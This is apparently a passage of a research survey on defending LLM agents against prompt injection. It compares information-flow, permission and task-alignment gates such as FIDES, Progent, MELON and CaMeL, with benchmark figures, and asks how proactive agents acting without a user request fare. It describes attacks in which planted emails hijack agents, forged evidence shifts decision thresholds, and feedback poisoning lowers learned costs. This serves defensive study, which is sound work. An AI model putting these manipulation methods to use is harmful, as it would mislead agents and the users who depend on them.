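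Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to their manager, and one of the emails contains an instruction to send private mail to an outsider. Once the model has read that email, its context is untrusted, so the integrity policy blocks the outgoing message whether or not the model followed the instruction. The confidentiality policy alone would not stop planted text from triggering a call, but it would limit the damage by allowing data to go only to people who already have permission to read it.

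### Hiding text from the planner

Applied this simply, the integrity policy also blocks the summary for the manager, because the model has read the same inbox. FIDES avoids this by using the variables and quarantined model of the Dual LLM pattern. It hides a field only if reading it would lower the integrity level of the planner's context, so the planner still sees the trusted parts of a result. The gate can require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message body. An attacker could still spoil the summary, for example by getting the quarantined model to leave it empty.

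Sometimes the planner needs information from the hidden text before it can continue. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner sends the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, and FIDES restricts the output to those two answers. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool.

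FIDES adds the type of the answer to its label. A yes or no carries at most one bit, a choice from a fixed menu carries a little more, and free text can carry any amount of information. A policy can then let the agent act on an untrusted yes or no but not on untrusted free text. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this limited endorsement relaxes the strict rule, but they think a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection. As in CaMeL, the sender can still influence whether the event appears and what it contains.

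FIDES's formal guarantee is also weaker than the noninterference that Garby and colleagues proved for their language. FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which rules out direct flows of secret data to outsiders. An observer may still infer something about the data from the agent's choice of calls. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because noninterference would forbid almost any publicly visible call after the agent had read a secret.

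### What the labels block in practice

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either. The researchers excluded cases they believed AgentDojo had scored wrongly, such as those where the gate had blocked the attacker's call.

The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. The test therefore shows that the gate works when the labels are right, but it doesn't measure how well anyone could label a real inbox. Narisetty and colleagues consider labelling a neglected problem in all such systems, and note that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted.

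The policies in this test also did not check tool arguments in general, so they would presumably have allowed a payment to an account number that an attacker changed in a bill, if the planner had handled the number only as a variable.

The labels cost the agent much of its usefulness. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
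|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text in variables recovered some of the loss in every setting except travel. Many travel tools could run in an untrusted context anyway, so the ordinary agent had no loss to recover from, and GPT-4o sometimes mishandled the variables. With o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

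Some of the failures would remain even with a better model, because many of the bank tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file lowers the context's trust level, and the gate then blocks the agent from scheduling the payment. Costa and colleagues consider these failures intended behaviour.

### Trusting parts of a screen

Labels are harder to assign when an agent works through a screen, because one screenshot may show a toolbar, a forum post and an advertisement. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) adapts the FIDES design to this setting in a system called SA-CUA.

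The user first draws up an allowlist of trusted websites and email contacts. Strangers can post on trusted sites, so SA-CUA treats part of a page as untrusted if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. It masks the whole screen, then uncovers only the parts its rules identify as the operator's. Anything the rules miss stays masked, so the agent may be unable to read a button, but the planner doesn't see a stranger's text. The gate also blocks clicks and typing in untrusted regions.

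A language model proposes the rules in advance from a page's accessibility tree, the structured description that screen readers use, with the text removed. A later check reads the text but can only withdraw trust, so claims of trustworthiness in the text cannot increase trust in the page. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, this labelling left no untrusted free text visible. An earlier system, which masks untrusted regions instead of uncovering trusted ones, left 44.1% of it visible.

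Seip and colleagues object to the yes-or-no answers that FIDES lets through, because a single bit can be enough to steer the planner into a branch the attacker wants. They instead check each value against an independent source. Suppose the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends `termcolor`. A component that has not seen the name works out from trusted sources what an acceptable answer would be. Ordinary code then compares the name with that expectation, and the planner may read and use the name only if they match. The attacker can make the check fail but can't make it accept a value of their choice.

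In tests based on RedTeamCUA, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, SA-CUA completed 86.2% of tasks with no successful attacks. The version of CaMeL that Foerster and colleagues built for computer use completed 18.5%.

SA-CUA still requires a clear request at the start, and a classifier sends vague requests back to the user. The allowlist and the masks would work without a request, but a proactive agent's general instruction to be useful would probably not pass the classifier.

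### Permissions written from the request

Task-based defences need less information about the data. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate whose rules specify which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. The gate blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything else.

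In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The agent now needs more tools, so the language model proposes a new policy that allows them. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes another policy that allows messages only to that name.

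Planted text could also prompt the model to propose new permissions. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one, using an SMT solver, a program that can settle logical questions about all possible values at once. If A(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*)

The new policy must not allow any call that the old one blocked. Restricting Slack messages to the user's own name meets this condition, but adding a tool does not, so it needs approval, either from the user or through a setting the user chose in advance. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call *monotonic confinement*.

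On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, with every policy expansion approved automatically to imitate a careless user. Monotonic confinement gives no protection when every expansion is approved, so the 1.0% depends on how well the language model wrote the policies. Keeping the first policy throughout gave 2.5%, and having a person review the first policy and every expansion gave 0%. Only 6% of the policy updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to consider. That proportion comes from user-requested tasks, most of which made the necessary tools fairly clear.

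Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product. They also exclude attacks that only change the agent's text.

All of the published tests of Progent start from a request, so we can only infer from its design how it would behave without one. The language model would have no task on which to base the first policy. The gate blocks any action that no rule allows, so each new kind of action would need approval as an expansion of the policy. Someone could approve all expansions automatically, but then the language model would be granting permissions based on incoming mail, some of which an attacker may have written.

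Progent also has *generic policies*, which people write by hand and which apply to every task, so they need no user request. In the AgentDojo test, a generic policy allowed harmless tools that only read information. A proactive agent with the same policy could use those tools but would need further permission to act. A user could turn a standing instruction into a generic rule, for example by allowing acknowledgements to the contracts department. A general brief is harder to turn into a rule because a proactive agent may take on almost any task and, as Shi and colleagues point out, a policy broad enough for every task is too broad to block attacks.

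### Comparing each action with the goal

In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) propose checking whether an action serves the user's goals, even if it looks harmless. A language model extracts every instruction from the user's messages and adds it to a list of user tasks. It then extracts the instructions in the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results, and scores each one from 0 to 1 on how much it contributes to each task on the list. For instance, looking up free meeting rooms scores high if the user asked to book one.

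Task Shield adds up an instruction's scores across all the user's tasks. If the total is zero, it flags the instruction and, if the instruction is a tool call, blocks it. The agent then receives a reminder of what the user asked for and can try again. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield reduced the success rate of the strongest attack tested from 47.69% to 2.07%. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could target the language model that does the scoring.

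If the user has made no request, the list of tasks is empty, so every action's total is zero and Task Shield would flag them all. Jia and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their published algorithm.

A developer could instead put a general goal on the list. Jia and colleagues mention that a system prompt might set a goal such as managing the user's calendar, but they did not test this. Such a goal would probably make the check too weak, because any contribution above zero is enough to pass, and accepting a stranger's invitation or deleting a meeting can each contribute to managing a calendar.

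*APEX* (2026) makes the comparison with the task more precise. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a language model turns the request into a contract that lists the permitted effects and where each argument may come from. When the agent proposes an effect, APEX tries to reconstruct its authorisation from the contract and a record of earlier tool calls. It doesn't carry labels through the model's reasoning, because labels can get lost when the model rewrites a value.

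APEX also plants unpredictable tokens in places from which no permitted path leads to an effect. If one turns up in a proposed action, the agent must have used information that was not permitted for the task. But without a user request, the contract would have no permitted effects to list. Even with a request, APEX does not cover harm that the contract allows. For example, if a user asks the agent to answer an email using the thread, an attacker who wrote part of the thread can influence the answer.

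### Running the agent again without the request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that a hijacked agent stops depending on the user's request. In a successful attack,

P(next action | request, earlier actions, tool results) ≈ P(next action | tool results)

An agent's next action normally depends heavily on the user's request. MELON checks for this dependence by running the model a second time with the same tool results, but replacing the user's request with a neutral prompt to summarise the material and carry out any instructions in it. It stops the agent if a tool call in the original run closely resembles one from the neutral run. The neutral run may reach the attacker's task before the original run does, so MELON saves all the neutral run's calls to compare with later ones.

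Suppose the user asks the agent to check the legal mail and confirm receipt of finalised contracts. The contracts department has sent a signed agreement that contains no instructions. In the original run, the agent replies to confirm receipt. In the neutral run, it only writes a summary, so the reply has no match and MELON allows it. If another email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox, a hijacked agent will try to forward it in both runs, and MELON will block the attempt.

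When a proactive agent works from a general brief in its system prompt, MELON has no user request to remove. Both runs have the same brief and the same email, and differ mainly in the added neutral prompt. If the agent confirms receipt in the original run, it may well do so in the neutral run too, and MELON would then flag a legitimate reply. This is an inference from the design, since Zhu and colleagues tested only agents with user tasks.

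Their false alarms support it, however. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON wrongly stopped nine of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. In the neutral run, the agent also found and followed the instructions, so the calls matched. Zhu and colleagues argue that these tasks are real security risks because nobody has verified the instructions. But an agent that handles incoming requests routinely has to carry out instructions from outside sources.

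Moving the general brief into the part of the prompt that MELON replaces would help in some cases. The agent might then confirm receipt in the original run and only summarise in the neutral one. But if the sender had written "please confirm receipt", the neutral run would probably reply as well, and MELON would block the reply, even though it would allow one to a sender who hadn't asked. The same would happen with a standing instruction to acknowledge contracts.

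Running more neutral prompts would not solve this. Zhu and colleagues give a bound showing that errors fall exponentially as more prompts vote, provided that legitimate actions score below the alarm threshold on average and hijacked ones score above it. If legitimate actions also score above the threshold, as they might without a request, extra votes make a false alarm more likely.

### Sources the request has named

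*ROPE* combines the two approaches by checking where the sensitive values in a call came from and using the request to determine which sources are acceptable. A value may come from the request or the user's account details, from an authenticated source that the request names, or from the user's protected records, such as a list of completed payments. A language model reads the request and chooses a rule for each sensitive argument before the agent opens anything untrusted. For example, if the user asks the agent to follow Alice's email, the rule can accept a value from a message that really came from Alice.

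During the task, ordinary code checks that each such value appears in full in an accepted source. The agent can change its plan as it learns more, as long as the values pass this check.

This flexibility helps when the request leaves details open. AgentDyn is a benchmark whose tasks depend more on what the agent finds along the way. Without attacks, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of its tasks with no defence, 36.7% with ROPE and 6.7% with Progent. The comparison comes from ROPE's developers. The attack success rate was 49.6% with no defence and 0.3% with ROPE.

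Without a request, ROPE would still accept sensitive values from the user's account details and protected records. It would not accept them from an email, even one from an authenticated sender, because nobody would have named an outside source. If the default rule for payments accepted recipients from the protected records, the agent could still pay a landlord it had paid before. A planted email might then prompt an unwanted payment to the real landlord, because the recipient would pass the check.

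### What source labels still allow without a request

Source labels work better than task checks when there is no user request, because they record who could have written something, regardless of what the user asked for. FIDES trusts the user, the model, the system prompt and the tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a later paper on label-based agents, makes similar assumptions. An agent triggered by a new email has no user message to trust, but its gate can still identify the email as external and refuse any consequential call based on it.

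This keeps the agent safe from planted instructions, but it also blocks much of what a proactive agent is for. Suppose the agent reads the contracts email to decide whether anything needs doing. Its context is now untrusted, so the gate blocks the acknowledgement, even if sending it would be sensible. FIDES treats replies to the user as harmless by default, so the agent could still summarise the email, ask what to do or suggest a draft. Of the four choices Tang and colleagues describe, the agent could stay silent, ask or assist, but not act.

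A standing instruction lets the agent do more. If the user has said to acknowledge every agreement from the contracts department, both the action and the question to ask about each email come from a trusted source. The agent can keep the email in a variable, have the quarantined model answer the question with yes or no, and reply if the policy accepts that answer. The sender can trigger the reply but can't make the agent send a payment instead.

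A proactive agent has no such rule for choosing which question to ask. Costa and colleagues suggest letting the quarantined model choose from a menu of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. This could work for a proactive agent too, but anyone who can write to the inbox could try to trigger any item on the menu, so whoever writes the menu has to decide which actions a stranger may trigger.

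The alternative is to label more of the mail as trusted. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so a system could trust everything from known colleagues. The planner could then read and act on their emails, but a label meant to record where a message came from would also let any colleague, or anyone who had taken over a colleague's account, direct the agent.

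## Why the guarantee changes when the agent decides when to act

A reactive agent can often do its job without trusting incoming mail, because its user has already decided that something should happen. A proactive agent has to make that decision itself, often based only on material that outsiders wrote.

### The rule for acting without a request

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out a rule for this decision that researchers still use. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that worked with Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for them to check and save.

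The agent either acts or doesn't, and the user either wants the help or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each one a value, which decision theorists call its utility (not the same thing as the utility that AgentDojo measures). Let *B* be the benefit of acting when the user wants the help, and *C* the cost of acting when the user doesn't, both compared with doing nothing. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the help, acting gains on average

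pB − (1 − p)C

The agent should therefore act when *p* reaches the threshold

p* = C / (C + B)

If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 0.5, and more harmful mistakes raise it. The threshold is also higher when someone is deep in another task, because interrupting them does more harm, and lower when someone is in a hurry, because failing to help them does more harm.

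Tang and colleagues extend the rule to an agent that can stay silent, ask, assist or act. In the simplest case, the value of each option is a linear function of *p*, and the agent takes the option with the highest value. Silence and acting have equal value when *p* is C/(C+B). Tang and colleagues add that *p* alone is not generally enough to decide, because a badly drafted reply or a risky action can do harm even when the user wants help.

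Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built a proactive agent around a similar threshold. It estimates both the probability that the user needs help and the probability that they would accept it. It offers help if

p(accept) ≥ C / (C + p(need) × M)

where *M* is the cost of failing to help. They tested it on ProactiveBench, which contains recorded events from coding, writing and daily life. About 23% of its offers were unwanted, compared with 50% for an earlier agent built for the same benchmark. The threshold only works if the probabilities are accurate, however. In a version with uncalibrated estimates of need, a fixed threshold of 0.5 did better than thresholds calculated from the costs. An attacker who can distort the estimates can therefore distort the agent's decisions.

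### Forged evidence and a false cost

Suppose a proactive agent can confirm supplier agreements on the user's behalf. A correct confirmation scores 10, and a wrong one scores −40 because it may commit the company to terms that nobody approved. The agent should therefore confirm only when the probability that the confirmation is correct is above 40/(40 + 10) = 0.8.

The user wants a confirmation in 20% of the cases the agent considers. An email saying that the agreement is final arrives in 80% of those cases and, because of ordinary mix-ups, in 4% of the others. When such an email arrives, the probability that the user wants a confirmation is

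p = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.04) ≈ 0.83

The agent acts. In 1,000 cases, it sends 160 correct confirmations and 32 wrong ones, for a net gain of 320.

Now an attacker starts sending similar emails in 20% of the cases where the user doesn't want a confirmation. If the attacker's emails and the ordinary mix-ups are independent, at least one such email arrives in 1 − 0.96 × 0.80 = 23.2% of those cases. The correct probability falls to

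p = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.8 × 0.232) ≈ 0.46

The agent should now stay silent, but if its calculation doesn't account for the attacker, it will still get 0.83 and act. It then sends about 186 wrong confirmations in 1,000 cases, for a net loss of about 5,800.

Even if the agent accounts for the attacker's emails, the attacker can try to change *C*, the harm the agent assigns to a mistake. Suppose the agent learns *C* from people's reactions, and the attacker responds to every wrong confirmation as though it were welcome. If this lowers *C* from 40 to 5, the threshold for acting falls from 40/(40 + 10) = 0.8 to 5/(5 + 10) ≈ 0.33. The agent still correctly calculates a probability of 0.46, but it now acts because that is above the threshold.

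| Situation | Agent's estimate of p | Threshold | Decision | True average value per email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.83 | 0.80 | Act | +1.7 |
| Agent unaware of the attacker | 0.83 | 0.80 | Act | −16.9 |
| Agent allows for the attacker | 0.46 | 0.80 | Stay silent | 0 |
| Agent allows for the attacker but has learned a false cost | 0.46 | 0.33 | Act | −16.9 |

The attack on *C* only works if the agent learns its costs from feedback that outsiders can influence. LookOut took its costs from default values or the user's own settings, but it learned its probabilities from which emails led the user to open the calendar. Tang and colleagues warn against treating acceptance as a measure of value, partly because an agent sees how people respond only when it has intervened.

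The attacker's emails do not need to contain any instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses the term "judgment manipulation" for attacks that exploit an agent's need to read data to make decisions. The paper proposes that an agent's decisions should depend only on the task-relevant content of untrusted data. This would rule out some kinds of manipulation, but not a false statement that an agreement is final, because the agent needs to know whether the agreement is final. A model also cannot identify hostile text by checking whether the text changed its behaviour, because legitimate evidence changes behaviour too, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out.

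### What a strict rule would forbid

One way to prevent such attacks would be a rule that untrusted data may never decide whether an action happens. Let A(*t*, *e*) be what the agent does, given trusted information *t* and untrusted information *e*. The rule requires that

A(t, e) = A(t, e′) for every e and e′

Let *e*′ be an empty inbox. If the agent does nothing when the inbox is empty, it must also do nothing when an email arrives, whatever the email contains. It could still do the same job every morning, but it could never respond to an event that an outsider might have caused. This follows from the rule, so a better model would not help.

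CaMeL avoids the problem because its guarantee allows untrusted data to determine which of the steps already in the plan run. A proactive agent with only a general brief has no such plan, so it can't have this guarantee unless someone writes a plan in advance.

The conflict also arises with Dongol's gate, which permanently removes risky tools when the agent first reads something untrusted. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) takes a similar approach and fixes a vulnerable payment agent by removing its payment tool at that point. If an incoming email triggers the agent and is the first thing it reads, the agent loses the payment tool before it has done anything, so it can never pay a bill that arrives by email.

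*Causality Laundering* (2026) sets a more flexible standard. Its gate, ARM, is meant to ensure that no privileged tool call influenced by untrusted data goes ahead without an explicit policy decision. ARM is not designed to track every indirect influence, because the model's internal reasoning is opaque. Under this standard, an agent can respond to an email, but someone still has to write a policy on which emails may lead to which actions.

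### Waking only on trusted events

A developer could let the agent start only on events that outsiders can't cause, such as a scheduled time, a button press or a change in a protected database. If the job also uses only trusted data, as a backup or a reminder does, the agent can keep the full guarantee.

Most of the work people want from a proactive agent involves untrusted data at some point. An agent scheduled to go through the mail at nine still reads what outsiders have written, and their text affects what it does. LookOut started its analysis when the user opened an email, which is a trusted event, but the sender's words affected whether the calendar appeared.

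A trusted trigger takes away the attacker's control over timing. It also makes the number of actions in each run easier to limit, so that a flood of emails can't make the agent send a large number of replies. But the agent may respond too late, for instance if a supplier writes at ten and needs an answer by noon.

### Choosing among routines written in advance

Untrusted events could also determine which routine the agent runs from a set that the user or the company has written, much like the menu of actions that Costa and colleagues suggest.

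*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) presents Baya, a system that aims to stop control-flow hijacking, in which untrusted text introduces new operations or branches. Baya does not cover "outcome manipulation", in which the text changes a value or selects a branch that the workflow already permits. Triggering a permitted routine at the wrong time is outcome manipulation, so the protection depends on which routines are permitted.

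The decision rule helps in choosing the menu. Suppose the agent only acknowledges receipt of an agreement, and a wrong acknowledgement loses 1 while a correct one still gains 10. The threshold is then 1/11, or about 0.09. Even if the attacker sends a matching email in every case where the user doesn't want a reply, the correct probability that the user wants one, given a matching email, falls only to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.8) ≈ 0.17, so acknowledging is still worthwhile. Under the same attack, sending confirmations that lose 40 when wrong would be a serious mistake.

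This calculation assumes that the attacker can't create new cases, but anyone can send an inbox thousands of emails. So even a routine that does little harm in a single unwanted run needs a limit on how often it runs. A routine that takes a value from the email, such as an account number, also needs a separate check on that value, as Bob's address did.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* gives some support for treating these routines as authorised. If a user explicitly delegates trust to outside content, for example by telling the agent to follow a recipe, the paper counts the resulting actions as authorised within the scope of that delegation. Someone who writes a routine delegates similarly, but in advance. A general instruction to be useful has no clear scope.

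Restricting an agent to routines gives it a guarantee by making it more like a standing-instruction agent. It can still judge which routine fits an event, but it can't handle an event nobody foresaw.

### Requiring endorsement

The agent could instead consider any action but require endorsement, most obviously from the user, before taking a consequential one. Horvitz treats asking the user as an option whose value is usually lower than that of acting when the user wants the help and higher than that of acting when they don't.

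In the supplier agreements example, suppose each question lowers the payoff by 1 because it takes the user's time and attention, and the user always answers correctly. Asking is then worth 9 if the user wants a confirmation and −1 otherwise. The agent should stay silent if *p* is below 0.10, act if it is above 0.975, and ask in between. It would ask at both 0.83 and 0.46, so the attacker's emails would produce questions instead of wrong confirmations.

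Users make mistakes, and at *p* = 0.46, asking becomes worse than staying silent if the user approves more than about 17% of the unwanted confirmations. The attacker can also make the user tired of answering questions by sending more emails. The wording of the question matters too, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a generic request for permission to "continue" hides what the user is deciding.

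A system can ask the user fewer questions by remembering earlier answers. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's long-term memory, requires the user to confirm a value derived from untrusted data before it can reach a sensitive action. Each confirmation covers one value and one tool, and lasts as long as the system keeps its local copy of the value. If the agent is proactive, an address the user approved for one email in March could still be approved in June, when a different email prompts the agent to write to it, even though the user hasn't approved this new use.

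Software can also endorse some values automatically, as SA-CUA does when it checks a package name against an independent source. Seip and colleagues consider this necessary because keeping all untrusted values out of consequential actions would rule out most realistic tasks. Asking a second language model whether the name is correct would be unsafe, because the name can contain text that causes the model to approve it.

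Seip and colleagues say that endorsement is impossible when a user tells the agent to follow the instructions on the screen and outsiders wrote all of them. A proactive agent that takes its task from an email is in much the same position.

### Two situations that look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an autonomous agent will always face some trade-off between obeying attackers and refusing legitimate requests. Suppose someone emails to ask for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If the agent cannot check whether this is true, it has to treat true and false claims of approval the same way.

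Their proof considers two situations. In one, the action is appropriate. In the other, it is inappropriate, but an attacker has made everything the agent observes look the same, including its memory and the results of any checks. Let π be the probability that the agent acts after seeing this evidence. It must be the same in both situations, so

P(acts in the attack) + P(fails to act in the legitimate case) = π + (1 − π) = 1

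At least one of these errors has a probability of 1/2 or more. An agent that always makes the same decision on the same evidence gets one of the situations wrong every time. A more capable model can't do better, because nothing in the evidence distinguishes the two situations.

Horvitz's rule takes into account how often each situation occurs and how much harm each error does, neither of which is part of the theorem. When the attacker is active in the earlier example, about 346 of every 1,000 cases include an email saying that the agreement is final. The user wants a confirmation in 160 of them. If the emails all look alike, the agent should not confirm in any of these cases, because the 186 wrong confirmations would do more harm than the 160 correct ones would do good.

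Checking who sent the email may not be enough. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's examples, an email asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Even if the agent knows who sent the email, it may not know whether the client is really waiting. Confirming the meeting serves the user's interests if the claim is true, but a false claim would be an attack that appeals to those same interests.

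The proof assumes that some claim that matters to the decision cannot be verified. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not prove that every deployment has such a claim. Whether it does depends on what the agent can check, what the attacker controls and which standard determines whether an action is appropriate. They predict that the problem will become more common as agents become more autonomous, but this is not part of the theorem.

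A typed request often prevents the problem. If the user asked only for a summary, no legitimate reply can be confused with the attack, so the agent can refuse without losing anything. But if the agent has only been told to be useful in general, the right decision may depend on the claim, and the theorem then applies unless the agent can check it.

### Checking the claims

An agent can avoid the trade-off for a particular claim if it can verify that claim through a trusted source. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian mention proving the sender's identity cryptographically, asking the user and checking external records. Each method works for only some claims, so an attacker can look for a claim that none of them can verify.

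A check that catches most attacks may be too weak for an action that could do serious harm. Suppose the agent looks up each agreement in a company register, and the check passes every genuine email but stops 90% of the attacker's. For an email that passes, the probability that the user wants a confirmation rises from 0.46 to 0.77, which is still below the threshold of 0.8. The check would have to stop about 95% of the attacker's emails before the agent should act without asking.

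### Limits that no benefit can outweigh

If a rule weighs only harms and benefits, a large enough benefit can justify almost any action. If an attacker convinces the agent that a confirmation would save an important account, the apparent benefit might rise from 10 to 200. The threshold would then fall from 0.8 to 40/240 ≈ 0.17, and the agent would act at 0.46.

This is why Tang and colleagues make the user's permission a hard limit and not another cost. In symbols, an action *a* is admissible only if

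a ∈ A(ledger) and P(severe loss from a > H) ≤ ε

A(ledger) is the set of actions the user has permitted, *H* is the largest acceptable loss, and ε is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it.

Attackers can influence these tests to different degrees. Neither the attacker's story about the client nor feedback that understates the harm of mistakes can alter the ledger, but the risk test uses the agent's beliefs about the situation. Suppose a wrong confirmation counts as a severe loss and ε is 0.05. At *p* = 0.83, the chance of a severe loss is 0.17, so the agent may not act. If forged evidence raises *p* to 0.96, that chance falls to 0.04 and the confirmation passes the test.

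Tang and colleagues suggest separate permissions for reading, drafting, making reversible changes, communicating with outsiders and making irreversible commitments. When confidence is low or the risk is high, the agent can fall back from acting to assisting or asking. They propose this in a survey and did not test an agent built this way.

The theorem still holds when the agent has hard limits. If the ledger doesn't allow refunds, the agent never pays an attacker's false claim, but it also never pays a genuine one without asking. The user or the company has chosen in advance which error to accept. If the ledger does allow refunds, the agent still has to decide whether each claim is true, and the theorem applies again.

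### Evidence from independent sources

The agent can also look for evidence that the attacker doesn't control. In the example of supplier agreements, suppose the company register, independently of the email, shows an agreement as final in 80% of the cases where the user wants a confirmation and 4% of the others. If the attacker can't write to the register, a final entry there raises *p* from 0.46 to 0.95. If the register merely copies the email, the entry adds no evidence.

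Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a formal guarantee in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*. They assume that an attacker can corrupt at most *k* independent organisations or systems. An action is *feasible* if corrupting at most *k* of them could explain all the evidence against it. Their software, called a certifier, allows an action only if it is the only feasible one, and otherwise refers the decision to a person.

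Suppose *k* is 1 and two sources disagree about who should receive a payment. Either could be corrupt, so both answers are feasible and the certifier does not pay. If there are three independent sources and two of them agree, only their answer is feasible, because the other would require two corrupt sources. In general, with *N* independent sources, the certifier can always recover the true value if

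N > 2k

Pandey and colleagues prove that no certifier can safely act when more than one action is feasible. Their argument resembles Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's. If two actions are feasible, the same evidence could have come from a world where the first is correct or from one where the second is, so either action would be wrong in one of those worlds.

Several sources for a fact may depend on the same system, so Pandey and colleagues count the smallest number of organisations or systems an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all the evidence for it. In their example, a software package's origin appears in the package registry, a signed build record and the code repository. The build record and the repository both depend on GitHub, so an attacker needs to corrupt only the registry and GitHub. Of 450 packages from the npm registry, 16% appeared to have three independent sources, but none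 really did.

Independent evidence was also scarce in a collection of 70,966 people and organisations under sanctions. About 15% appeared on the lists of three or more separate authorities, and roughly three-quarters appeared on only one. Even these figures may overstate how much independent evidence there is, because authorities can share information. With only two independent sources, the certifier can detect that one is wrong but can't tell which.

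Some facts, such as the account number on an invoice, have only one source. The certifier must then check them against a *trusted anchor*, which is information outside the attacker's control. For an invoice, the certifier pays only if the bank's records match the account to the payee's name and the account is on a list the company has already approved.

Pandey and colleagues tested the certifier on simulated payments with five language models. In 54 of the 80 cases for each model, an attacker controlled one of five documents. Four of the models always followed the planted instruction when they read the corrupted document. An ordinary agent using one of these four made the wrong payment in 72% to 100% of the attacks, while the certifier allowed no wrong payments with any model. With only 54 attacks per model, the true failure rate could still be about 5%. The attacker stayed within the assumed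 limit of one corrupt source and did not adapt to the live models' responses.

The guarantee depends on a trusted description of the task. Before the certifier reads any untrusted evidence, the user's intent must determine which operation to perform, which transaction it concerns and which sources count. The evidence can only supply the missing values. Pandey and colleagues warn that without this description, a corrupt source could direct the agent to a different transaction, and the certificate would be valid for the wrong transaction.

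A standing instruction to pay any invoice that matches an approved purchase order could supply much of this description. A proactive agent with only a general brief would have to choose the transaction itself. Independent sources could help it establish facts, such as whether an agreement is final, but not whether the user wants the agent to confirm it. Only the user can settle that, so in Pandey and colleagues' terms it is a fact with a single source, and the agent needs the user's permission as its trusted anchor.

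## Tests on tasks the user has requested

Most published tests of these defences begin with a typed request, so the agent has the user's permission for the task from the start. This favours defences that rely on the request. The requests vary in how much they leave open, so the tests also give some idea of what happens when the user specifies less.

### AgentDojo scores in 2025 and 2026

In the best-known results, from 2025, CaMeL using o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. No attack covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues, who collected the reported overheads of several defences, note that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Progent, also in 2025, reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, and its developers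 reported a reduction from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench.

Later tests with other models found greater drawbacks to protection. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on AgentDojo with five models. It excluded the office setting because the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in about half of the cases there. This left 57 tasks and 389 attack cases from the bank, Slack and travel settings.

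One of the ten defences was DRIFT, a looser kind of fixed-plan defence. In *DRIFT* (2025), a planner model uses the user's request to write the expected sequence of tool calls and a checklist for their parameters. If the agent later departs from the sequence, another model decides whether to allow it. A further component removes from the agent's memory any instructions that conflict with the request. DRIFT can therefore adapt to what the agent finds, but its protection depends partly on a model's judgement.

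The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking:

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 63.2% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 73.7% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 57.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 63.2% | 45.6% |

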